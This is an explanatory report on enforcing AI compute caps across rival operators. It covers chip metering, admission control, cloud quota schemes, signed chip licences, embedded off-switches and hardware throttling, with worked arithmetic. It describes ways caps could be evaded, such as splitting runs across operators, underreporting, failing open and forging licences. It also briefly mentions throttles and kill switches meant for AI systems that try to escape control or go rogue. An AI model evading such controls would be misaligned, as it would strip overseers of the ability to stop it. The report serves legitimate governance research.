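# Enforcing compute limits locally under a policy shared by competing operators

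## What a compute limit is, and where it can be enforced

A compute limit is a rule that caps how much computing power someone may use for artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, processors built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of them at once. Governments, chip makers and AI developers have proposed limits to stop anyone building dangerous systems unsupervised, to hold back a rival state, or to slow the whole field down.

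A limit has to take effect at an enforcement point, which is a chip, node or datacentre that can refuse, slow or stop a computation. A node is one server, usually with about eight accelerators and the links between them. Each enforcement point belongs to an operator, the company or state body that runs the machines. But the limit often applies to the total across many operators, who compete, are in different countries and have good reasons to hide their usage from one another.

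### Why regulators look to computing power

The usual case for compute limits comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared computing power ("compute") with the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people) and found it easier to control for four reasons. It is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable because an owner can withhold a chip, whereas nobody can call back a dataset that others have copied. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, a handful of firms control the supply. Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties and no other input high on any.

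The supply chain still fits that description. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need.

Detectability looks weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of all 20.2 million. Epoch looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm, so a government with its own intelligence services would probably find more. Satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s,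 but may miss smaller ones.

Compute may also be an imperfect measure of danger. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which reached superhuman performance at predicting protein folding with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A limit meant for large general-purpose models would miss such a system, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the kinds of chip developers use for AI could also change.

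### Three kinds of limit

A capacity limit caps the hardware an actor can use at one time. It can be measured in chips, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), or in total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a datacentre gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Capacity is the easiest of the quantities to check, because an inspector can count chips even when they are switched off.

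A cumulative limit caps the total computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), over one training run or over a period such as a year. The basic estimate is a multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries for AI regulation, estimates that 10²⁶ operations take around 60,000 H100s 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the same utilisation, 30,000 chips would take 180 days, and 6,000 chips about two and a half years. A capacity limit therefore slows a large run without ruling it out. A cumulative limit also covers slow runs, but someone has to count operations for months and decide which computations belong to the same run.

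So far, lawmakers have mostly used cumulative compute figures to trigger duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it was revoked in January 2025. A trigger requires the same measurement as a cap, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

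A limit on use restricts computation according to its purpose. It might allow inference (running a finished model for its users) but forbid training. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the US remote-access rule makes a similar distinction by exempting "commercial recommender systems", such as those behind online shops and social media, from its licence requirement. Counting chips or operations cannot determine whether a job is exempt.

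### What each enforcement point can measure

The data differ with the level of the hardware, and so do the ways of distorting them.

| Level | Data available there | Data missing there | Ways to distort the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Its own operations, memory accesses, power draw and traffic on its links | The job those operations belong to, the customer, the activity of other chips | Tampering with counters through firmware |
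| Node | Activity of its accelerators, traffic between them and with other nodes | The full size and purpose of a job that runs on many nodes | Reshaping the workload, usually at some cost in speed |
| Datacentre | Customer details, chips and hours booked, network layout and traffic, power | The customer's code and data, and the customer's use of other operators | False identities, several accounts, disguised workloads |
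| Rival operators taken together | No shared record by default | One customer's combined use | Splitting work between operators |

Chips already contain much of the instrumentation needed for metering. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and link traffic. Because these counters were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces, Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an owner who wants to cheat. Even with an accurate count, it would be hard to tell what the chip was doing, since training a language model and simulating the weather can both take 10²⁰ operations.

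Management software on a node can monitor all the accelerators in the server and the traffic that leaves it. The traffic is useful because nodes that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job. But a run on 60,000 accelerators occupies about 7,500 nodes, so each node handles only a tiny part of it.

The datacentre operator has the broadest information about a customer's use of compute. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on interviews with cloud companies and on their privacy policies, reports that operators already record who the customer is, what hardware the customer booked and for how long, how much power the machines drew and how much data crossed the network. Billing records alone are enough to calculate the most computation a customer could have done, which is the hardware's peak speed multiplied by the hours booked. Readings from the chips narrow the estimate.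 Customers would find it hard to falsify the billing records, though they can give a false name. Cloud services are normally designed so that operators cannot inspect a customer's code or data.

That last gap matters most for limits on use. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI workloads from signals such as chip utilisation and memory traffic, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs from an MIT computing cluster. The software reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The result may not carry over to commercial datacentres, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. An error rate of 5% is also high if each false alarm means a report to a regulator. Ansari points out that no one has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Power readings are also ambiguous, because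 they can show that a large cluster is busy but not whether it is running AI or other work, such as climate models and molecular simulations.

All of this also assumes that an operator monitors its customers on a regulator's behalf. A developer that owns its datacentre is both operator and customer, so a regulator relying on its logs has to trust the developer to report honestly on itself.

### Who decides, and what carries out the decision

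Measuring a computation and deciding whether to allow it are separate tasks that different parties can perform. Network engineers made this distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) describes how a network handles requests to reserve bandwidth for a user. A "policy decision point", typically a remote server, decides whether to allow the reservation, and a "policy enforcement point" on the router accepts or refuses it accordingly. For a compute limit, the counterpart of the remote server is the policy authority, the party or group of parties whose decision the enforcement point carries out.

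Admission control means checking a request against policy before the work may start or continue. Suppose a customer asks a datacentre for 8,000 accelerators for 30 days. Following the steps of the router design, the exchange would run like this:

1. The datacentre's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, holds the request.
2. The scheduler applies any local rules. A local refusal settles the matter, but a local approval does not.
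3. The scheduler sends the request to the policy authority, with the customer's identity and the amount of computing power.
4. The authority answers, and the scheduler starts the job or rejects it.
5. The authority may change its decision later, in which case the scheduler has to stop a job that is already running.

The connection between an enforcement point and the authority can break, and Yavatkar and colleagues list this among the failures that a design must provide for. An enforcement point that fails open keeps admitting work while disconnected, so an operator can escape the limit by cutting the connection. If it fails closed, it refuses work, so anyone who can cut the connection, including a hostile state, can halt the datacentre.

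The router design assumes that a central server decides for machines under one administration, but rival operators have no common administration. The operator's own managers, a national regulator, a treaty body or a committee of competitors could control the same scheduler or chip, and its technical quality is irrelevant to which of them should.

Digital signatures let the enforcement point recognise the authority's decisions, whoever the authority is. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone who has the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If someone alters a single character, the check fails, and forging a signature without the private key is not feasible in practice. A chip could therefore accept a signed permission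 that arrives over an untrusted network. Signatures do not prevent copying, so a permission also has to name the machine it is meant for and carry an expiry date or a one-time number. Otherwise an operator could keep reusing it.

Attestation gives the authority evidence about the enforcement point. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe three roles in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An attester is a device that produces signed evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. In their example, when a computer starts up, code in read-only memory measures the next program, typically by computing a short fingerprint of it, before handing over control. That program then measures the operating system. The verifier compares the signed measurements with reference values for unaltered software, and a network switch might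 admit the computer only if they match. Similarly, a policy authority could refuse permission to a node whose metering software had changed.

Nothing on the device can measure the first layer of the chain before it runs, so someone else, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. This is a serious weakness among rivals, because a state that distrusts the chip maker or its government has little reason to believe the device's attestation. Rivals also receive no attestation from chips in undeclared buildings.

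### Three operators under one cap

Suppose several governments agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Three competing operators, A, B and C, each adopt a stricter local cap and stop any customer's run at 5 × 10²⁵. A developer trains a model at A for 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, saves the partly trained model, then trains it for the same amount at B and again at C. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20% over the global cap, even though all three operators obey their own rule, their meters are accurate and every machine would pass attestation.

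On the earlier estimate, each stage would take 60,000 H100s for 36 days. *Governing Through the Cloud* anticipates this manoeuvre and recommends that operators track the computing speed available to each customer as well as the total compute used, because a cluster of that size is conspicuous even if rented briefly. A developer willing to wait could respond by renting fewer chips for longer. The study also calls for standardised reporting that combines figures across operators, which would require A, B and C to disclose their customers' use to a common body.

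Lower local caps would avoid the disclosure. If each operator stopped at a third of 10²⁶, the three together could never exceed the global limit. But A would then have to turn away a developer who wanted 6 × 10²⁵ from A alone, even though the agreement allows a run of that size and the allowances at B and C were unused. If a fourth operator joined, the caps would have to be recalculated. Cloud companies have the same problem when dividing a shared budget among their own servers, and they have more flexible ways to do it, but in their case one company owns every machine and can read every counter.

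## Cloud quota systems: one limit held at many machines

Cloud companies routinely hold a customer to one limit across many machines, none of which can observe the customer's total use. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) named the problem and gave a simple example. A company with 10 hosting centres wants to limit a service to 100 megabits per second (Mbps) in total. If each centre allows the full 100 Mbps, the service can reach 1,000 Mbps. If each centre allows 10 Mbps, the total stays within the limit, but the service gets only a tenth of its allowance when all its users connect through one centre.

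The example shows both ways a shared limit can go wrong. Overshoot is use beyond the limit. Stranded capacity is allowance that stays unused although someone wants it. Engineers have four basic schemes for dividing a limit, and each can be judged by the most overshoot and the most stranded capacity it can produce.

Suppose four operators agree to a joint cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on everything they compute. Each operator has 100,000 chips, and each chip performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

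combined rate = 4 × 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

time to reach the cap = 10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10²⁰) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7.2 days

The assumed chip speed is nearly twice the speed implied by the earlier estimate of 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At the lower speed, the cap would last about 13.5 days.

### A central counter

One server can keep the running total. Before each piece of work, an operator sends the server a request stating how much computation the work needs. If the total plus the requested amount fits under the cap, the server adds that amount to the total and approves the request.

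The server has to make the comparison and the addition in one indivisible step. Suppose 10²⁴ FLOP remain and all four operators request that amount at the same moment. If the server reads the total four times before updating it, it approves all four requests, and the operators end up 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the cap, or 3%. For N operators and requests of size q, the worst overshoot is (N − 1) × q. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) prevents this by running the check and the count as a single script inside a database, which no other request can interrupt, so the overshoot is zero. The server rejects only requests larger than the remainder, so less than one request's worth of capacity goes unused.

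The drawback is that all work depends on one service. Guan spreads the counter over several database servers and accepts that their totals may briefly differ, because he would rather keep answering requests than count exactly. That is sensible for web traffic, but parties to a cap on dangerous training runs would probably prefer an exact count, even if some requests went unanswered.

Guan also points out that when a limit resets on fixed dates, a user can use the whole allowance just before the reset and the next one just after it. If the cap of 10²⁶ applied to each calendar year, the four operators could start a week before New Year and compute 2 × 10²⁶ in about two weeks. A rolling window, which counts everything in the preceding 365 days, prevents this. It requires storing a timestamp for every request, which takes a lot of memory for a website with millions of users but very little for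 a few hundred training jobs.

### A fixed split

The lower local caps considered earlier for operators A, B and C are a fixed split, which rules out overshoot. If the budget is B, each of N operators receives a permanent share of B/N. With four operators, each receives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

When a budget is split equally and permanently among four operators, one idle operator leaves a quarter of it unused. In the worst case, only one operator has work to do and 75% of the budget goes unused, or (N − 1)/N for N operators. Raghavan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on ten servers across North America that shared a limit of 5 Mbps. When they moved all the demand to four of the servers, a fixed split left those four with 2 Mbps in total.

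### Local counters with periodic reports

Operators can also count their own use and report it at intervals. Everyone adds up the latest reports and stops when the sum reaches the cap. In the worst case, the sum is just below the cap after one round of reports, and all the operators run at full speed until the next round arrives. So:

worst overshoot = R × τ

Here R is the combined rate and τ is the reporting delay, which is the time between rounds plus the time a report takes to arrive. The overshoot is at most 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP with hourly reports, about 0.6% of the cap, and at most 14% of the cap with daily reports. This scheme strands no compute, since no operator stops before the reported total reaches the cap. With hourly reports, the operators could avoid the overshoot by stopping when the reported total reaches 99.4% of the cap, but they would then risk stranding the remaining 0.6%.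 The bound only holds if R includes every chip the operators could switch on.

A licence that lets chips run for 30 days without metering is an extreme version of the same thing, because nobody learns how much the chips have computed until the licence ends. In 30 days the four operators would perform about 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the cap.

Raghavan and colleagues built limiters of this kind for network traffic. Each limiter measures the traffic at its own site and sends its estimate to a few randomly chosen others several times a second, so the estimates spread through the group. One version then discards data packets at random, with probability (demand − limit) ÷ demand. If the sites together receive 125 Mbps against a limit of 100, each drops a fifth of its packets. This version failed to hold the total down with more than 50 limiters because it needs very fresh estimates. Another version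 divides the limit according to the number of active connections at each site, which changes more slowly than traffic. It still worked with 490 limiters, but Raghavan and colleagues could not prove that it always settles on the right division. Stanojević and Shorten, in *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, criticised the early designs as unpredictable.

These limiters control the rate of traffic, so they can correct an excess within seconds by letting less through. With a cumulative compute cap, the operators can only deduct an excess from a later budget. That deduction comes too late if the extra 0.6% let a developer finish a forbidden model.

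### Leases from a central budget

A lease is a part of the shared budget that one operator may spend without asking again. It resembles a reservation in a 1986 database method. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) deals with long-running transactions that all draw on one quantity, such as the stock in a warehouse. Each transaction requests a reservation for some of the stock, and the database grants it only if there will be enough stock no matter which earlier reservations are used or cancelled. The transaction can then use its reservation at any time and in any order relative to the others, even if messages arrive late or the connection drops temporarily.

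For a compute budget, the steps would be:

1. An operator asks a central ledger for a lease of size L.
2. The ledger deducts L from the unallocated budget before it replies.
3. The operator's own meter deducts work from the lease as the chips perform it.
4. When the lease runs low, the operator asks for another. If it stops work early, it returns the remainder.

At every moment, the computation already done, the unspent leases and the unallocated budget add up to B. None of them can be negative, so the computation done can never exceed B, however slow the messages are.

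Capacity is stranded when one operator has used up its lease and the ledger is empty, while the other operators hold leases they are not using. With N operators and leases of size L, at most (N − 1) × L is stranded. That is 0.4% of the cap if a lease covers one hour of one operator's work (1.44 × 10²³ FLOP), and 10% if it covers a day. If each lease is a quarter of the budget, it is 75%, the same as for a fixed split. Very small leases behave like a central counter, because operators have to ask permission constantly.

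Expiry dates can free stranded leases, but if an operator goes silent, the ledger does not show how much of its lease the operator has used. Returning the full amount to the budget could cause an overshoot of up to L for each silent operator. The safe rule is to count the whole lease as used until the operator proves that some of it was not.

A licence for a period of time can also be a lease if the ledger deducts the most that the chips could compute in that period. For one operator's 100,000 chips over 30 days, that maximum is 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Issuing even one such licence would exceed the cap.

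The following table assumes that all operators follow the rules and can communicate.

| Scheme | Worst overshoot | Worst stranded capacity | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | None | Less than one request | Nearly exact |
| Fixed split | None | (N − 1)/N of the budget | 25% stranded if one operator is idle, 75% if three are |
| Hourly reports | R × τ | None | 0.6% overshoot |
| Leases of one operator-hour | None | (N − 1) × L | 0.4% stranded |
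| Unmetered 30-day licences | R × 30 days, minus the cap | None | Four times the cap in total |

### Borrowing unused quota

A fixed split wastes less if busy machines can borrow from idle ones. Chowdhury, Shah and Lee (2026), in *Hardware-Transparent I/O Governance in Disaggregated Heterogeneous Storage*, describe a system that the software company Oracle runs in its storage clusters. It limits how many read and write operations a customer may perform per second across all the storage nodes. Each node starts with an equal share and then adjusts it five times a second:

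1. The node updates a running average of the customer's use across the cluster, in which the newest reading counts for 20%.
2. It compares the average with the customer's limit and plans to close half of the gap.
3. It raises or lowers its own share accordingly, but by no more than 5% of its capacity at a time.

The engineers tested this on eight nodes with a customer that wrote to one node after another. Without a limit, the customer reached 144,000 operations per second. Under a limit of 32,000 with a fixed split, it got between 9,700 and 26,000. With borrowing, its rate briefly rose to 35,400, 11% over the limit, and after about 10 seconds stayed within 5% of 32,000. When the engineers switched off a node, throughput fell by 48% and recovered within 15 seconds. Oracle ran these tests on its own product and compared it only with a fixed split.

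The 5% step matters because the nodes act independently. If several detect the same idle capacity at once, they all claim it. In a simulation with three nodes, the customer's average rate over two seconds missed the limit by more than 5% in 54% of cases. With 20% steps, this rose to 92%. So borrowing makes use of idle capacity but, unlike a fixed split, doesn't guarantee that the customer stays within the limit.

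Treating each loan as a transfer can keep that guarantee. In *Structural Analysis and Optimal Design of Distributed System Throttlers* (Siami and Skaf, 2017), pairs of neighbouring servers compare how much demand each has turned away. The server that turned away more gains quota and its neighbour loses the same amount, so the sum of all the limits never changes.

Oracle's engineers also had to limit how much unused allowance customers could save. An early version let customers save it indefinitely, so databases that had been idle overnight built up hours of allowance and then monopolised the disks for minutes when they became active again. The current version caps savings at one second's worth. A yearly compute budget with unlimited carry-over would have a similar flaw, since four operators who saved their allowance for four years could then perform 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

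### When the connection fails

All the schemes except a fixed split need communication, so their designers have to decide what happens when communication fails. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs on clusters of machines, makes this a setting. Its administrators can install an "admission webhook", an outside program that the cluster consults before it accepts a request to create or change something. The webhook plays the role of the policy authority. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* documents a field named `failurePolicy`, which applies when the webhook returns an error or does not answer in time (10 seconds by default). The cluster accepts the request if the field is set to `Ignore` (failing open) and rejects it if the field is set to `Fail`, the default (failing closed).

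Failing closed can cause problems even without an attacker. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns that when a webhook is down, it blocks even requests that comply with every rule. A webhook that runs on the cluster it guards can also block its own restart, if the restart needs its approval. By the same logic, a ledger for compute leases should not run on machines that need its leases. The guide recommends that webhooks that modify requests fail open, with a separate check afterwards to enforce the policy. In KEDA, a Kubernetes add-on, even validation checks fail open by default, according to *Admission Webhooks* in its version 2.13 documentation.

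In the compute example, one operator that fails open for a day can perform 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.5% of the cap. If it fails closed, 100,000 chips sit idle. Leases are a compromise, because an operator can keep working through an outage but must stop when its lease runs out. A one-hour lease covers short network faults, while a one-day lease would also cover most repairs but tie up more unused capacity.

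Local counters are more vulnerable. Raghavan and colleagues point out that if every limiter loses contact and counts only its own traffic, the total can reach N times the limit. In that case, the four operators would each spend the full 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Raghavan and colleagues propose that each limiter lower the overall limit by 1/N for every peer it loses, until only its fixed share is left. With a cumulative cap, the operators would have to divide the remaining budget. If they had already spent 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the connection failed, each could spend another 5 × 10²⁴.

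### Applying the schemes to rivals

Cloud companies can trust their own counters. Raghavan and colleagues assumed that limiters report honestly and left hostile conditions to future work. Suppose one of the four operators reports only half its computation. The reports then add up to 10²⁶ after 8.3 days, when the true total is 1.14 × 10²⁶. This 14% overshoot is far larger than the 0.6% from hourly reporting, and more frequent reports would not reduce it. Leases fail in the same way if the operator's meter deducts only half the work.

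An operator could also exaggerate its needs. Under Siami and Skaf's rule, quota moves towards whoever claims to have turned away the most demand. With leases, an operator could reserve budget it doesn't intend to use, to stop a competitor's training run. Departments of one company have less reason to do this, and their managers can intervene. Competing operators would need limits on the number of unspent leases, or a charge for holding them.

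Capping individual customers or training runs also requires knowing which one each computation belongs to. Guan's counter records each request under a user ID, and Raghavan and colleagues assumed that a site can tell which traffic belongs to which service. In the earlier example, a developer trained one model at three operators in turn. If it registered under a different name at each, even a perfect central counter would show three unrelated customers with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. The joint cap in this section avoids the problem by counting everything, but it also restricts harmless work.

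Ownership matters most, because the owner of a cluster controls the gate. A Kubernetes administrator can change `Fail` to `Ignore` with one edit. The official documentation also gives an example of a "breakglass" permission, which exempts chosen users from a check in an emergency. These are ordinary tools inside one company, but an operator under a treaty would administer its own cluster, and its rivals would have no reason to rely on its settings. They might not trust the central ledger either, because whoever runs it can delay a competitor's lease and can tell from the size and timing of requests when a competitor starts a large training run. Joint control of the ledger would address the delays but not hide the requests.

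A fixed split requires the least from rivals, since it needs no ledger and no exchange of usage data. It could even work without meters. If the cap of 10²⁶ applied to each year, an operator with about 2,000 chips could run them continuously and stay within its quarter of the cap, so inspectors would only have to count chips. Each operator in the example has 100,000 chips. To keep them all, it could run them for only about seven days a year, and it would have to convince its rivals, through meters it cannot falsify, that the chips were idle the rest of the time.

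## Chip licences and embedded off-switches

One way to convince rivals that chips are idle is to make the chips idle by default. Each chip then works only while it holds a compute licence, a digitally signed message that permits a stated amount of use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a US think tank, sketched an early version in which a hardened module on every high-performance AI chip would block the chip unless its firmware and operating licence were up to date.

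*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes kill switches as systems for rapidly shutting down a process that seems to be causing harm. A switch that needs a signal fails open, so the process keeps running if the owner blocks the signal, whereas a licensed chip fails closed, stopping when its permission runs out.

### Licensing through firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, described a deliberately minimal version called offline licensing. The chip maker would deliver it as an update to the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The main purpose was to make stolen and smuggled chips useless. "Offline" means that the chip needs no network connection, since its owner can bring in the licence as a file. The process runs as follows:

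1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. The owner reads the chip's identity number and sends it to the regulator, possibly with details of the chip's location and purpose.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.
4. The chip checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is plausible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
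5. The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
6. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On an Nvidia A100 running at 1.41 gigahertz, that would last about 8.2 days. The licence runs out through use and has no expiry date, so an unused one remains valid.

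Step 5 requires memory that the owner cannot rewrite. For chips without it, Petrie's fallback is a random number that the chip generates each time it starts and includes in its licence request. The regulator signs a licence for that specific request, so an old licence fails because it was signed for a different number. The chip then needs no record of past licences, but its owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

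In the basic design, switching off the chip also erases the rest of its current licence. That would waste part of a shared compute budget, because a central ledger has to count the erased part as used unless there is proof that it wasn't.

The main design needs three security features. Firmware verification stops the chip from running software that the manufacturer did not sign. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older, signed version that has no licence check. Secure non-volatile memory keeps the record of used licences when the power is off.

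Petrie argued that the H100 appears to have all three. According to Nvidia's product brief, the chip authenticates its firmware and has rollback protection. Rollback protection requires secure memory to store the lowest permitted version number, so Petrie inferred that the chip has such memory. He did not know how much of it was free, and it might be only tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used up one of 100 spare bits, each would have to last about 18 days to cover a chip's five-year life.

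On these assumptions, Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chip makers could deploy the system within a year.

### What engineers have built since

More than two years later, no chip maker appears to have released such an update. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and off-switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes. However, Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks hardware features under licence, and the research organisation RAND has compared offline licensing to it.

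Nvidia has moved towards monitoring instead. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, says the company's fleet software reports on chips but cannot disable them. Nvidia now requires AI cloud companies outside the US to install it, according to a Vietnamese news report (CafeF, *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*). The company also sells a hardware "kill switch", but this runs on a separate processor and stops misbehaving AI agents (Gulf News, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*); it does not license chips. Nvidia called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control, and an open invitation for disaster" in a blog post that a forum user reposted (erek, *NVIDIA Reassures Customers*). As of November 2026, Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, knew of no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel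 admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a student project at Princeton, is probably the closest public test. Forzani wrote a kill switch in circuit code, which engineers use to make chips, and verified it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine 64-byte commands and rejected repeated ones. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, and the security circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. These results support the claim that on-chip authentication needs little time or chip area. But the switch acts when it receives a command, so the project did not test a chip that stops by default, and nobody has attacked a physical version.

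### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Firmware licensing has a single point of failure, because an attacker who gets past one check controls the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting the check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right.

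Each block obtains its own licence by generating a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to the policy authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. A valid licence adds to the block's allowance, and each operation the block permits subtracts one. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. When it returns to zero, the block stops performing its normal function and the chip's calculations go wrong.

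Each random number has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years, the authority would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. The chance that a new number matches an old one would be about 10⁻²⁵.

Petrie's estimate of the space this takes is easy to check. A compact circuit for verifying signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors per gate:

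transistors per block = 9,000 × 4 = 36,000, or at most 40,000 with the other parts

share of an H100 = 10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

The arithmetic is right, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough. Payment cards need extra circuitry to resist attackers who measure a chip's power use or deliberately cause faults, and Petrie's figure leaves little room for it. Power measurement is not a concern for the main design, which stores only a public key and so has no secret to leak. Protection against induced faults would still take space, but even if it tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors. Fitting the blocks into the chip's layout without slowing it down may be harder than finding the space.

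Redundancy makes physical attacks much harder. If an attacker disabled 99% of 10,000 blocks, 100 would still be interfering with the chip's work. The attacker also has to avoid damaging the useful circuits beside the blocks. But if every block has the same design, a logic error or a broken signature method lets an attacker defeat them all at once.

Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip. One uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in a block and gives the authority a copy. Each licence has to reveal 50 bits that the block picks at random. An attacker who recorded the first 100 monthly licences would know at most half the secret, so forging a licence would require guessing about 25 bits. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

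The blocks also create work and new ways to fail. For an operator with 100,000 chips, each round of licensing requires a billion signatures, or about 11,600 per second if licences are daily. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of malfunctioning, about 1% of chips would have at least one faulty block. A power cut erases every allowance, so a datacentre that lost power and its connection at the same time could not restart until new licences arrived. Petrie proposes licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or on storage devices. Delivery on storage devices would work if a cable were cut, but would not help if the authority refused to sign new licences.

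### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. In the RAND version of offline licensing that Ansari describes, the chip falls back to 1% of its performance. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) at Princeton studied finer control of performance by simulating an A100 and restricting four resources: the size, delay and bandwidth of its L2 cache (fast memory shared by the whole chip), and access to the "shared memory" inside each core.

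The tests covered the two phases in which a language model answers a request: prefill, when it processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, when it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The table shows how much performance was lost when a resource fell to one-eighth of normal or delay rose eightfold.

| Throttled resource | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
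| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% |

Prefill reuses a lot of data, so a cache that is too small slows it down, but it has enough other calculations to run while data arrives. Decode has few other calculations to run, so delays in data arriving slow it down. An authority that wanted to slow both phases would have to combine throttles.

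The throttles mostly did not slow six other kinds of program, including scientific and graphics software, whereas switching off cores slowed almost everything. The throttles took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, which is about 57 microseconds at the A100's speed, so the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds looks like a mistake.

Slowing chips delays a breach of a cumulative cap but doesn't prevent it. The four operators considered earlier would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 7.2 days at full speed, 36 days after an 80% cut and nearly two years at 1% of full speed. Ma and Forzani simulated only inference, so training may not slow by 80%. They were also mainly concerned with an AI system that tries to escape control, and they assumed that nobody can alter the chip, though a rival state with its own laboratory might be able to.

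### What a chip can enforce

A chip can enforce a limit on its own running time. Petrie chose clock cycles for the firmware design because every AI chip can already count them. Multiplying the number of cycles by the most operations the chip can perform per cycle gives an upper limit on operations, but a loose one, since an idle chip uses up cycles as fast as a busy one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget in FLOP instead. That would match a compute cap more closely, but it needs a reliable operation counter as well as a clock.

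According to the same proposal, such budgets would make training runs above a certain size impossible without a renewed licence. This holds only if the budgets are small. To keep 100,000 chips from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP together, each chip's budget would have to stay below 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed assumed for the four operators, a chip reaches that in 29 days of full use. If a developer could rent all 400,000 of the operators' chips, the budget would have to run out in about a week. Every user would then have to renew that often, including a hospital or a search company that never trains a large model.

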